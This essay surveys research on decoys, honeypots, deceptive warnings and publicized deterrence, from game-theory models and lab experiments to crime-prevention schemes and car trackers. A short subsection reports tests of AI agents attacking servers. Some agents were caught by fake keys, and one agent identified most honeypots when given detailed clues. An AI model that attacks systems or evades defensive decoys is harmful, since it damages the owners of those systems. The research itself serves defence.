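In Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, the attacker knows that the defender may have misrepresented the payoffs by up to a known amount. They prove that an attacker who plans for the worst case behaves exactly as if he believed the defender's version of the payoffs. Suppose server A appears to be worth 8 and server B 5, and either figure could be wrong by up to 2. In the worst case they are worth 6 and 3, so the attacker still chooses A. If A is really worth 6 and B is worth 7, he has chosen the less valuable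 server despite allowing for deception.

This result depends on how the attacker deals with uncertainty. If he knew from experience that defenders usually exaggerate the value of honeypots and understate the value of real servers, he could choose B. Gould and Vamvoudakis also show that a defender who plans for the worst case gains nothing from deception, because the attacker might choose well by luck.

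The payoffs in such models are hard to connect to real networks. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticizes well-known honeypot games for using abstract constants that aren't tied to financial losses or standard scores for software flaws. The models show when a honeypot would change an attacker's decision, but not how many honeypots a particular company should buy.

### When to announce decoys

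The defender should almost never reveal which targets are decoys. If she builds four in the first example and the attacker learns which they are, he puts all 10 units into the real object and succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, which is worse for her than building no decoys.

Merely announcing that decoys exist can deter an attacker. Suppose he would gain 20 by destroying a real object and an attack costs him 8. He sees five objects, each with a protection of 6, and has a 25 percent chance of destroying each one. If he thinks they are all real, he expects to gain 5 × 0.25 × 20 = 25 and attacks. If the defender tells him that four are decoys, he expects to gain only 5 and stays away. An attacker whose costs were below 5 would attack either way, and if he couldn't tell the decoys from the real object, the announcement wouldn't change his 25 percent chance of success.

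Announcing the decoys is risky because it gives the attacker a reason to investigate. An attacker who could identify the real object for 3 of his 10 units would now do so, expect to gain 10.8, and attack. His chance of success would rise from 25 to 54 percent. In this example, the defender should announce her decoys only if attackers who can't investigate outnumber those who can by more than about 15 percent. She should therefore test how well her decoys withstand inspection before she announces them.

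Whether the defender should disclose the share of honeypots also depends on what attackers already believe. In the honeypot example, an attacker without a detector breaks even when two-thirds of the machines are honeypots. If the true share is 80 percent and he thinks it is half, the defender gains by correcting him. If the true share is 20 percent and he thinks it is 80, she should keep quiet. Experimenters have also tried telling human attackers about decoys in the laboratory.

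A company with no honeypots could make the same announcement, so attackers have reason to doubt it. Pointing out the honeypots would prove the defender's claim but make them useless. An outside auditor could instead certify how many there are.

A defender who mainly wants to study or catch attackers should keep her decoys secret, because she needs them to attack the decoys. Police who publicize their decoy cars give up some arrests in the hope of preventing more thefts.

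## Laboratory experiments with human attackers

The models of false warnings assume that an attacker withdraws when a warning leaves him with nothing to gain on average. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on people they recruited online.

### The insider-attack game

Each participant plays an employee who tries to steal data from six company computers. Two security analysts can each monitor one computer at a time. Each computer displays the points he wins if nobody is watching, the points he loses if an analyst is watching, and how often analysts watch it. After he picks a computer, he may see a warning that an analyst is monitoring it. He can then attack or withdraw for zero points. Everyone plays four rounds of 25 turns.

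An attacker who targets one of the computers in the first round gains 5 points if it is unmonitored and loses 5 if it is monitored, and analysts monitor it 36 percent of the time. Under the scheme designed for a perfectly rational attacker, 100 visits to this computer produce 36 true warnings, 36 false warnings and 28 visits with no warning. In theory, the attacker attacks only when there is no warning, because he then knows he is safe. Across all the computers, the theory predicts attacks on about a third of turns.

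People attacked far more often. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, compared three groups:

| What players saw | Players | Turns on which they attacked | Prediction for a rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Warnings, about half of them false | 98 | 79.4% | 33% |
| The same warnings, with the percentage that were false | 96 | 81.1% | 33% |

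The warnings prevented about a fifth of attacks instead of two-thirds. Players who saw one still attacked almost three-quarters of the time. Telling them how often the warnings were false made no detectable difference, although the theory assumes that attackers know this rate and act on it.

Players who ignored the warnings weren't necessarily making a mistake, since attacking after a warning was no worse on average than withdrawing. Cranford and colleagues found no difference between the groups in total points. The experiment therefore shows that most people ignore a warning when attacking and withdrawing have the same expected payoff, but they might heed one if attacking meant a clear expected loss.

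### Why fewer warnings worked better

Cooney and colleagues first tried to improve the scheme by changing the share of false warnings. They fitted a statistical model to players' choices and used it to calculate the best rate for each computer. Because players nearly always attacked when they saw no warning, the calculated rates produced more warnings. Players then took less notice of warnings, and the defender did worse than under the original scheme.

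They then showed fewer warnings overall but kept the same share of them false. With a quarter fewer warnings, 100 visits to the computer described above produce 27 true warnings, 27 false warnings and 46 visits with no warning. An analyst is now watching during 9 of those 46 visits. This is a mistake against a rational attacker, who attacks whenever he sees no warning and so finds the computer unguarded 37 times instead of 28.

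Against human players, the number of attacks the defender prevents is the number of warnings she gives times the share that players obey. If they obey a quarter of 72 warnings, she prevents 18 attacks. If she gives 54 warnings, she prevents more than 18 as long as players obey more than a third of them.

Players obeyed rarer warnings more often. In the second round, they attacked after 83 percent of warnings on computers that showed one at least 77 percent of the time, 71 percent on computers that showed one between 62 and 77 percent of the time, and 61 percent on computers that showed one less often. These figures pool several versions of the game, and the computers also differed in their rewards and penalties, so the frequency of warnings may not explain the whole difference.

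Cooney and colleagues think that frequent warnings desensitized players. A player who obeyed every warning under the original scheme would sit out about two-thirds of his turns, so he had good reason to try attacking despite a warning, and about half of those attacks succeeded. When warnings are rarer, he gives up fewer turns by obeying them. He may also become more cautious after an analyst catches him on a turn without a warning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because reducing the number of warnings also made attacking without a warning riskier. But players in every version still attacked on more than 96 percent of turns without a warning, so the risk on those turns can't have deterred them much directly.

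Cooney and colleagues calculated the defender's loss from each attack according to the chance that the computer was unmonitored. Over the whole game, the defender lost the most without warnings and less with the original warning scheme. Cutting warnings by a quarter on every computer reduced losses further, but in the last round this did worse than the original scheme because it too often gave no warning.

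Adjusting the frequency of warnings for each computer gave the best results. The adjusted schemes cut warnings by up to half on tempting but risky computers, such as one with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 9, and hardly at all on less tempting ones. One adjusted scheme returned to the full number of warnings in the last round and then did better than the original scheme, which gave the same number, apparently because players had learned to take warnings more seriously.

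### A model of the player's memory

In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulate how a player learns. Their program estimates the value of an attack by averaging its records of similar situations, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. It attacks if the average is above zero. It stores its estimates as well as the actual outcomes.

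Suppose a player expects to win 5 after each of two warnings. He attacks both times, winning 5 the first time and losing 5 the second. If he remembers only the outcomes, they average zero and he withdraws next time, but if he also remembers expecting 5 each time, the average is 2.5 and he attacks again. A version of the program that stored only outcomes attacked about 49 percent of the time, while the version that also stored expectations matched the human rate of about 79 percent. Cranford and colleagues describe this influence of past expectations as a form of confirmation bias.

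The match between the program and the players' choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers revised the program after seeing how people played. A simpler explanation for those choices is that players had little else to do. Still, the program helps explain why disclosing the share of false warnings had so little effect. In the 2021 study, a version that didn't use the disclosed percentage predicted players' choices better than one that did.

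Individual players also differed widely from the averages. Almost half of those who saw warnings attacked on more than 95 percent of turns, while others usually obeyed. Cranford and colleagues propose adapting the warnings to each attacker's history, which requires the defender to recognize returning attackers.

### Professional attackers and decoys

People who play an online game for small payments may have no experience of breaking into computers. For *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, whom clients hire to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them. On the first day, each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated office network with 50 real machines.

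The researchers added 50 decoys to some of the copies. The decoys answered scans much as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. They also told some participants that there might be deception on the network, which was true for those whose copy had decoys and a bluff for the rest.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the first day's results for 123 participants. One measure was how often participants tried EternalBlue, an attack on a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers had left open on several machines.

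| Group | Participants | Average successful exploits reported | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Participants who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no announcement | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 9 |
| No decoys, announcement | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no announcement | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Decoys, announcement | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2 |

The decoys hindered the attackers. Participants on networks with decoys reported fewer successes and aimed an average of 23 commands at real machines, compared with 32 on networks without decoys. Fewer of them took valuable files, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. All of them set off a decoy alarm before they reported breaking into a real machine.

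The effect of the announcement alone is much less certain. On networks without decoys, participants who heard it reported little more than half as many successes as those who didn't, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. Some participants blamed deception that wasn't there, including one who wrote, "I spent the majority of the day going down rabbit holes".

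Perhaps the announcement had little effect because it changed few participants' beliefs about whether they faced deception. Participants rated whether they had faced deception from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Their ratings averaged 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without, compared with 3.21 with the announcement and 2.58 without it. The second difference could be due to chance.

On networks with decoys, participants who heard the announcement touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who did not hear it. They aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 in the other group.

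Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the announcement led participants to look for the deception. The drop in logins could instead mean that participants recognized the decoys and avoided them, but they kept setting off decoy alarms all day, and only one expert correctly identified any. That expert also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

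Secrecy may instead have wasted more of the attackers' effort. Participants who faced decoys without the announcement received 3,015 messages that an EternalBlue attack had failed, nearly three times as many as any other group. They may have kept retrying because they blamed their tools or themselves. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that a defender who discloses her decoys may get earlier alarms while wasting fewer of the attackers' attempts.

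Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. Some of their evidence compares the group that had both decoys and the announcement with the group that had neither, so it can't isolate the announcement's effect. Comparing the two groups with decoys supports the narrower conclusion that a vague announcement led to earlier alarms and didn't make the decoys useless. The researchers also tested many measures without reporting all the null results, and they usually gave everyone in a session the same condition, so differences between sessions could have affected the results.

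The wording of an announcement may also matter. *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) describes pilot studies for Tularosa in which participants who were told specifically about decoys started more slowly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that disclosing details such as the decoys' brand or locations would make the system less effective.

Other experiments support the finding on decoys more than the finding on announcements. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues gave computer specialists false responses to some of their commands. Fewer of these specialists completed a data theft than participants in a group without deception, and those who succeeded took longer. But none of the participants knew about the deception. Close replications are rare because many researchers publish too little detail. *Honeyquest* (2024) identifies seven earlier works that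 provide most of the information needed for replication and partly confirms their findings.

### AI agents as attackers

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out each step of an attack. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model 60 chances to steal records from a test server. In the first condition, a debugging page leaked a real access key. In the second, there was no debugging page. In the third, the page showed a fake key that raised an alarm when the agent used it.

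| Debugging page | Successful thefts | Sessions in which the server blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Displays a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the page had already stopped all the thefts, so the fake key couldn't prevent more, but it did let the server identify and block the attacker. In two exploratory runs with another model, the agent ignored decoys elsewhere on the server because it found a real key first.

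Ghifiardi also found that authorized users can touch decoys. In another run, an AI agent with legitimate access and a valid key used the fake key instead, and the server blocked the agent.

Detailed clues can make an attacking agent much better at recognizing decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent correctly identified 19 percent of open-source honeypots without help and 97 percent when its instructions included specific clues. These clues were much more detailed than the hint in Tularosa. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which lures agents into a decoy machine with a trail of planted clues. In tests on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each, no agent exploited the real target.

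### What the stakes change

In the insider-attack game, players earned $1 for taking part, plus a bonus of 2 cents a point, up to $4.50. If an analyst caught a player attacking a computer with a 5-point penalty, the player lost 10 cents and went on to the next turn. A real employee might lose his job the first time he was caught. The 79 percent attack rate is therefore almost no guide to how many real insiders would ignore a warning.

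Comparisons between groups are more informative, since everyone played for the same money. Even so, a warning that bored players learn to ignore might frighten someone who risks prison. The finding that people obey rarer warnings more readily probably applies best to offenders who repeatedly face small penalties, such as Cooney and colleagues' examples of speeding drivers and fare dodgers. Someone planning a single attack cannot learn by trial and error how often a defender bluffs.

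The red teamers in Tularosa had realistic skills but risked nothing by setting off an alarm. They had one day, while over half said their usual jobs last a week or more. A patient intruder might have moved more cautiously or found more of the decoys. The red teamers' behavior is still good evidence against the claim that decoys work only on attackers who don't suspect them.

Neither experiment measured deterrence in the usual sense of persuading someone not to attack at all. A player could withdraw from one computer, but he stayed in the game and could try another on the next turn. The red teamers had contracts to attack the network, so an announcement could change only how they attacked it.

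## Crime prevention schemes: what publicity did to crime rates

The experiments in the previous section couldn't show whether an announcement keeps people from offending at all. Police records give some indication, because crime prevention schemes often become public before they start. If crime falls after the announcement but before any patrols or cameras are in place, they can't have caused the fall. Smith, Clarke and Pease (2002), in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, call such an early fall an anticipatory benefit.

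They searched the published research and found usable reports on 211 project sites. Only 52 sites had reports that gave a start date, counted crimes often enough and for long enough beforehand, and let readers separate the project from other schemes in the area. At 22 of the 52 sites, crime fell before the project started. For seven of the 22, the report also gave a plausible reason.

Smith and colleagues conclude that anticipatory benefits are not rare, but their count is weaker evidence than it looks because they included any drop in crime before the start date and ran no statistical test. Crime figures for a small area rise and fall by chance, so many projects would happen to start just after a fall even if announcements did nothing.

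In Vancouver, car crime in commuter parking lots fell after the announcement of a bicycle patrol but before the patrol began, and it didn't immediately rise when the patrol ended. In the English town of Burnley, crime started to fall a month before the first street camera went up. Most of the decline came with the first few cameras, and the last three-quarters of the cameras brought only a trivial further drop. Offenders may have assumed that the whole system was already running.

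### A decoy van in Stockton

*Assessing the Police Use of Decoy Vehicles* (Sallybanks, 2001) describes a decoy van used by police in Stockton-on-Tees, in northeast England. The police used it for a year before publicizing it, which makes the effects of the decoy and the publicity easier to tell apart. Thieves took 115 Ford Transit vans in Stockton in 1996. A panel of local business people bought a used Transit for £2,500, and the police spent about £1,500 more adapting it to trap a thief inside. They disguised it as a builder's van, with tools in the back and food wrappers in the cab. In April 1997 it led to the arrest of a thief and of the person who received his stolen goods. The police ran a media campaign from April to July 1998.

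Smith and colleagues compare vehicle crime in Stockton with vehicle crime in the rest of the police force's area. Stockton's was slightly lower in the year of the covert operation, and the gap widened once the publicity began. They warn against concluding that the publicity achieved more than the operation, since the earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable.

There are other reasons for caution. In March 1998, just before the campaign, the police arrested two gangs of prolific van thieves, which could have reduced thefts without any publicity. In April, the force switched to a new computer system, so crime figures from before and after the switch may not be comparable. Over Sallybanks's full study period, from August 1995 to December 1998, Transit thefts fell by 60 percent in Stockton and by 56 percent in the rest of the force's area. Most of Stockton's fall therefore probably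 had a wider cause, unless the van frightened thieves across the region. Sallybanks found significant falls in Stockton in the quarter after the first arrest and during the media campaign, but both were short-lived.

Police in Kent, in southeast England, publicized a trial of decoy cars in three areas in 1998. Vehicle crime rose in two of them, and in the third it fell slightly and then rose. CAN-SEBP, a Canadian website on evidence-based policing, still lists bait vehicles as a tactic that isn't based on research.

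### Other reasons for an early fall

Smith and colleagues list ten possible explanations for an early fall in crime, and most have nothing to do with what offenders believe.

Regression to the mean is one reason burglary can fall after a scheme is funded. Suppose burglaries in an area average 20 a quarter, but chance makes the figure 15 in some quarters and 25 in others. If the government funds schemes in areas that have just had 25, those areas will average 20 in the next quarter, a fall of 20 percent, even if the schemes have no effect.

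The season can have a similar effect, because officials tend to act when crime is at its worst and may be about to fall anyway. Some schemes also start work before their official launch. Police who hope for funding may record too many crimes beforehand and then go back to normal. A graph of three-month averages can also show a fall in June a month early, because the average centered on May includes June.

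The preparations themselves may also reduce crime. Workers who put up street lights also act as extra witnesses. Officers who survey residents learn more about local crime, and they may try harder because they want the scheme to succeed.

Only two of the ten depend on offenders' beliefs. Offenders may think equipment is working before it is, or publicity and rumor may lead them to imagine measures they can't see.

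### Burglary schemes in England

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, had better data for separating these explanations. They studied 21 burglary prevention schemes in northern England funded by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A typical scheme covered about 4,000 households and combined several measures, such as better locks, gates across alleys and extra patrols. All had some publicity, most often newspaper articles, leaflets or longer campaigns. Few addressed offenders directly.

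Schemes with formal publicity tended to reduce burglary more. The correlation was 0.44, which, when squared, implies that publicity accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in success between schemes. However, Bowers and Johnson also tested many other variables, including social conditions and management styles, and publicity was the only one in that analysis to reach statistical significance. Testing many variables will often produce one such result by chance. Bowers and Johnson also acknowledge that better-run schemes may have been more likely to publicize themselves.

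Changes within each scheme over 18 quarters provided stronger evidence. Burglary tended to fall when a scheme increased its publicity or involved more agencies, even after allowing for trends in the surrounding area. The amount a scheme spent per household made no detectable difference. On average, the reductions seemed to follow the publicity by one or two quarters, which is some evidence against the explanation that schemes publicized themselves more because they already had a fall in burglary to report.

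Publicity was also fairly cheap. A stand-alone publicity campaign cost £17,900 on average, compared with £24,698 for the average measure. Four of the five most cost-effective schemes ran one, but about three would be expected to by chance, since 12 of the 21 schemes ran such campaigns.

To test for an anticipatory benefit, Bowers and Johnson added 21 schemes from the English Midlands. They compared the burglary rate in each of the 42 areas with the rate in the rest of its police force's area. In the quarter before launch, this ratio was lower on average than it had been over the previous seven quarters (t = −3.01). Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

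They then considered the explanations that Smith and colleagues had listed:

| Possible explanation | What Bowers and Johnson report |
|---|---|
| Seasonal dip | They compared each area with its surroundings, and found no similar dip a year earlier |
| Inflated crime figures to win funding | Recorded burglary did not jump in the quarter when the Home Office invited bids |
| Changes in how police recorded crime | Sixteen police forces would have had to make the change at the same moment |
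| Work that began early | Records from the northern schemes made this unlikely, and the fall remained when they used each scheme's own start date (t = −2.51) |
| Regression to the mean | The ratio had been fairly stable for seven quarters |
| Better-informed or more motivated officers | Not tested |

Bowers and Johnson make a good case against seasonality and manipulated figures as explanations, but are less convincing on whether schemes began work early. Several schemes started spending money before their official start dates. Bowers and Johnson say that most of this money went on meetings and preparing bids, but they also suggest that some schemes wanted a head start. They had much less information about the Midlands schemes.

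Regression to the mean also remains possible. A stable ratio rules out a brief spike just before the areas applied, but chance variation can last longer than a quarter. The Home Office invited bids in November 1998, looking for the areas with the worst burglary problems. If areas qualified on their figures for the previous year or two, bad luck would have raised the ratio slightly throughout that period. The ratio would then have dropped in the first quarter of 1999, the quarter before launch in the main analysis.

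The case for publicity also has a gap, because only five of the 21 northern schemes had formal publicity before their official start. If offenders' beliefs caused the early fall, most offenders must have heard about the schemes by word of mouth. Comparing the early fall in those five areas with the fall in the other 16 would test the effect of publicity directly, but Bowers and Johnson do not report that comparison.

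The size of the early fall is another reason for doubt. They estimate that the anticipatory benefit prevented nearly half as many burglaries as the usual method attributes to the schemes' entire time in operation, typically two years. It would be surprising if rumors alone prevented so many more burglaries per quarter than rumors combined with locks, gates and patrols.

If the early fall was genuine, evaluators have underestimated many schemes. Suppose an area has 100 burglaries a quarter for seven quarters, 80 in the quarter before launch and 80 in every quarter afterwards. An evaluator who averages all eight quarters before launch gets 97.5 and credits the scheme with preventing 17.5 burglaries a quarter. Leaving the quarter just before launch out of the average raises the estimate to 20 a quarter, and the scheme also deserves credit for the 20 burglaries it prevented before launch. Bowers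 and Johnson recommend this correction, which increased their estimate of the northern schemes' total benefit by more than half. But if the early fall was regression to the mean, the correction would credit the schemes with a fall that would have happened anyway.

### General advice and local news

Most crime prevention publicity does not announce anything new. *Crime Prevention Publicity* (Riley and Mayhew, 1980) reviewed British campaigns that told people to lock their cars or warned them of the consequences of breaking the law. People usually remembered seeing the campaigns but rarely changed their behavior.

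In 1979, the Home Office spent about £100,000 on advertisements in northern England telling drivers to lock their cars. Police checked more than 25,000 parked vehicles in the campaign areas and a comparison area, before and after the campaign, and the researchers found no improvement in locking. Thefts of vehicles fell by less than 1 percent in the campaign areas and by more than 13 percent in the comparison area.

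A television campaign against vandalism in 1978 did little better. One advertisement warned boys that the police might knock on their door that night, and another urged parents to supervise their sons. In a survey, 96 percent of parents said they had seen at least one of the advertisements. Repairs for vandalism in schools fell by 7.1 percent in Manchester, where the advertisements ran, and by 8.5 percent in Bradford, where they did not. Repairs to public housing fell in Manchester and rose in Bradford, but Manchester's had already been falling for a year before the campaign.

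Publicity about a change in the law or its enforcement had much better results. Britain introduced breath tests for drivers in 1967 with a campaign that explained the new law, and road casualties fell by 11 percent the following year. In the Dutch city of Groningen, the police announced that they would soon take action against drivers with worn tires. Drivers there were twice as likely to replace worn tires as drivers in a comparison city.

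Riley and Mayhew attribute the difference to what offenders already know. They cite a Swedish estimate that a drunk driver could travel to and from central Stockholm once a week for 25 years, on average, before the police caught him. A driver with that experience has little reason to believe a poster about the risk of arrest. News of a new law or crackdown gives him a reason to think his experience is out of date.

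The signaling models lead to the same conclusion, because a store can post a sign about prosecuting shoplifters whether or not it has any detectives. In one American department store, such general signs had only a small effect, but signs marking particular types of clothing as frequent targets of shoplifters reduced theft of those items to almost nothing. Riley and Mayhew suggest that thieves may have expected staff to watch those items more closely.

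In most of the successful cases, real enforcement accompanied the publicity, so it is hard to know how much the publicity contributed on its own. Britain's television license, which every household with a set had to buy, is an exception. Campaigns about vans that could detect unlicensed sets persuaded many people to buy a license. The campaigns worked about as well in regions where no vans were operating, probably because people assumed the vans were there.

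*Crime Prevention Publicity Campaigns* (Barthe, 2006), a guide for American police, recommends focusing publicity on one type of crime in a small area and stressing the risk of arrest rather than the punishment. It also recommends announcing where and when extra patrols will take place. Bowers and Johnson suggest leaving out those details so that offenders overestimate the risk everywhere. Lazear's speeding example suggests that police should name the place only when the average risk would deter few offenders.

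### Stickers in a Welsh valley

Researchers can separate the effect of a defense from the effect of news about it when the publicized defense turns out to do little by itself. Laycock (1985), in *Property Marking*, studied such a scheme in three villages in a South Wales valley. Police gave residents pens to mark their belongings with their postal code, and door or window stickers announcing that they had done so. The chief constable wrote to every household, local television covered the launch in November 1983, and officers went from door to door. Of 2,234 households, 72 percent displayed a sticker.

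Reported burglaries fell from 128 in the year before the launch to 74 in the year after. Only the households with stickers benefited:

| Households | Burglaries in the year before | Burglaries in the year after | Burglaries per 100 homes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,614 with a sticker | 91 | 35 | 5.6 and 2.2 |
| 620 without a sticker | 37 | 39 | 6.0 and 6.3 |

Households that joined and those that didn't had similar burglary rates at first, so the later difference is unlikely to be because safer households joined. Burglars don't seem to have moved on to homes without stickers, either. Shavell's diversion effect may have been weak because so few homes lacked stickers and because the low hills around the valley isolated it. In earlier American schemes, which fewer households joined, participants had fewer burglaries but the city's total did not fall.

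The marks themselves seem to have achieved little. Police returned no stolen goods because of them, and burglars took only two television sets and two hi-fi units that owners said they had marked. In the village with the most burglary, participants also suffered fewer thefts of cash, which they could not mark. Laycock concludes that the sticker worked there because burglars took it as a sign that residents were on their guard, and that any believable warning might have worked as well.

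Some of the fall may have come from householders making fewer false reports. The largest drop was in thefts from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. Laycock cites an estimate that as many as 80 percent of such thefts were by householders who emptied their own meters and reported a burglary. Householders may have felt less able to do this after the police had visited and persuaded them to join the scheme.

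During the second year, burglary started to rise again, and Laycock expected it to return to its old level. But in June the report on the first year came out, and newspapers and television declared the scheme a success. Burglary fell almost to zero for the rest of the year. Laycock said in a lecture, quoted by Smith and colleagues, that "the burglars read the newspapers". The timing fits that explanation, but this was one valley with about six burglaries a month, so the arrest of one or two busy burglars could have had the same effect.

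Schemes elsewhere have not always worked. In a Swedish suburb of about 3,500 homes, where at most 30 percent of households took part, Knutsson found no reduction in burglary, even among participants. The Welsh scheme was unusual because nearly everyone heard about it, probably including the burglars. Police visited almost every home in the valley, and they believed many local offenders lived there. Laycock doubts that police could inform burglars so thoroughly in most other places.

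### Should police exaggerate?

If news of a scheme can reduce crime before the scheme exists, police might be able to prevent some crime by announcing schemes that never happen. Smith and colleagues propose testing this. In their example, police publish pictures of three car models that thieves often steal, say they use these models as decoys, and describe an arrest they made with one. Thieves would then have the most reason to suspect the easy-to-steal cars they look for. The police could then find out how many decoys they can claim for each one they use. They could also use informants to tell offenders what the police want them to believe.

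Smith and colleagues think a fictional crackdown might even reduce crime after its supposed end. They cite a review by Sherman, which suggests that crime tends to stay low after a real crackdown for about as long as the crackdown lasted. The police could use that time to introduce more lasting measures.

They admit that this means lying or exaggerating. They defend it by arguing that the policing the public would choose is closer to the false picture than to the truth. They also ask how different this is from a covert operation, in which the police already disguise what they are doing.

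A plainclothes officer briefly deceives the people nearby, but a false announcement in a newspaper deceives everyone who reads it. Residents who think decoys protect their street may take less care to lock their cars. They also can't complain that they lack policing if the police have told them they already have it. People would choose more policing, which is a reason to provide it, or at least to tell them they don't have it.

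Riley and Mayhew see "obvious ethical problems" in exaggerating the risk of detection, and add that such claims would eventually lose credibility. Barthe compares repeated threats without enforcement to crying wolf and warns that they damage relations with the community. People who have caught the police in one lie may also ignore a true warning, including one meant to protect them.

Police can get some of the benefit without saying anything false, for example by announcing that some parked vans are decoys but not how many. Bowers and Johnson favor such vague publicity. They want offenders to overestimate the risk, so this approach won't satisfy anyone who objects to misleading people by any means. But residents would at least have no false statement to rely on.

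### How long a bluff can last

A bluff can work for a while. Drivers have reported slowing down for speed-camera signs where there were no cameras. But the effect can fade even when the enforcement is real. Both falls in vehicle theft in Stockton were brief, and the effect of the breath-test law declined soon after its first year.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly offenders could see through a bluff. Suppose the police claim that one van in ten is a decoy when none is, and thieves initially give the claim a 50 percent chance of being true. If it were true, there would be only a 12 percent chance of stealing 20 vans without hitting a decoy. After 20 such thefts, thieves should therefore lower their estimate to about 11 percent. Five thieves who each steal a van a week and share their experiences would reach that point in four weeks. A thief who believes the claim and stops stealing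 learns nothing from experience, so the bluff lasts longest with cautious thieves who don't talk to bolder ones.

A single arrest with a real decoy would reverse this, because thieves who heard of it would know that decoys exist, though not how many. A police force that occasionally used a decoy and publicized the arrests could therefore keep the threat believable without lying, but thieves would gradually discount it again if the arrests stopped.

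## Hidden, visible and dummy protections compared in the field

Economists have measured what happened to car theft in American cities, where thieves couldn't tell which cars had a Lojack tracker, and in Mexico, where Ford's dealers advertised which models had one. Their results allow a rough comparison between hiding a defense and publicizing it.

### The hidden tracker

Lojack is about the size of a deck of cards, and an installer can hide it in many parts of a car. It sends no signal until the owner reports a theft and the company switches it on remotely. The police can then follow the signal, even into a warehouse.

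Lojack entered Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 American markets by the end of 1994. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of the paper by Ayres and Levitt, reports that car theft has since fallen by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Theft also fell outside the central cities, but by less.

Like the hidden safes in Shavell's example, hidden trackers can make stealing any car less profitable. Suppose a thief gains $1,000 from stealing an ordinary car and loses $10,000 if the car has a tracker, because the police catch him. One car in ten has a tracker. If he can't tell which, he loses $100 on average per theft (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $10,000), so he leaves all the cars alone. If he knows which cars have trackers, he steals the others and gains $1,000 each time.

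The owner who pays for a hidden tracker gets little of this benefit, since thieves are as likely to choose her car as any other. She mainly gains a better chance of getting it back. Ayres and Levitt estimate that buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people buy trackers. They also estimate that in high-crime areas, an extra tracker's benefit to society was about fifteen times its cost.

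In the example, hidden trackers deter the thief only if more than one car in eleven has one. Real thieves seem to be deterred by far fewer. Ayres and Levitt estimate that theft falls by 60 percent when only 2 percent of cars have trackers. This may be because professionals steal many cars. At that rate, a thief who takes 100 cars a year has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one with a tracker.

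The main threat to the American result is that Lojack didn't choose its markets at random. If it favored cities where car theft had just peaked, theft might have fallen there anyway. Rates of other crimes barely changed, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation, but better factory locks could have reduced only car theft.

### The publicized tracker

From 2001, Ford fitted Lojack free of charge in selected new models in four Mexican states, which include the country's two largest metropolitan areas. The cars had no warning sticker, but Ford's distributors publicized the models in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to estimate how thefts changed in four groups of cars:

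| Cars | Thefts a year before the program | Estimated change in thefts a year | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with trackers, program states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models without trackers, other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, program states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 percent. Thieves made up for about 18 percent of that fall by stealing the same models in states without the program. In the nearest of those states, within 320 kilometers, the risk of theft for these models rose by 156 percent. In the United States, by contrast, theft fell in the areas around the protected cities.

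Gonzalez-Navarro finds no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, and suggests that they were supplying a market for parts from particular models. The evidence on switching is weak, because thieves took so many other cars in the program states that the range in the table's third row allows for 165 extra thefts a year, more than the program prevented.

Displacement also makes the program harder to evaluate. If Gonzalez-Navarro had compared protected cars with the same models in other states, he would have overestimated the fall in thefts at 66 percent, because thefts in the comparison group had risen. He instead compared each group with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. This estimate could still be wrong if demand for these Ford models changed at the same time for some other reason. However, theft rates were flat before the program, and he estimated a 43 percent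 fall when he used only distant states for comparison.

After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the service, and only 60 percent did. A thief could no longer be sure that a protected model had a working tracker, yet the reduction in theft shrank only from 51 to 44 percent. Perhaps thieves didn't know that owners could let the service lapse, or a 60 percent chance of a tracker was enough to deter them.

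Ford had hoped the trackers would help it sell cars, but the protected models didn't gain market share, and Ford ended the program in 2006. Lojack then sold trackers to any car owner, which made it harder for thieves to know who had one.

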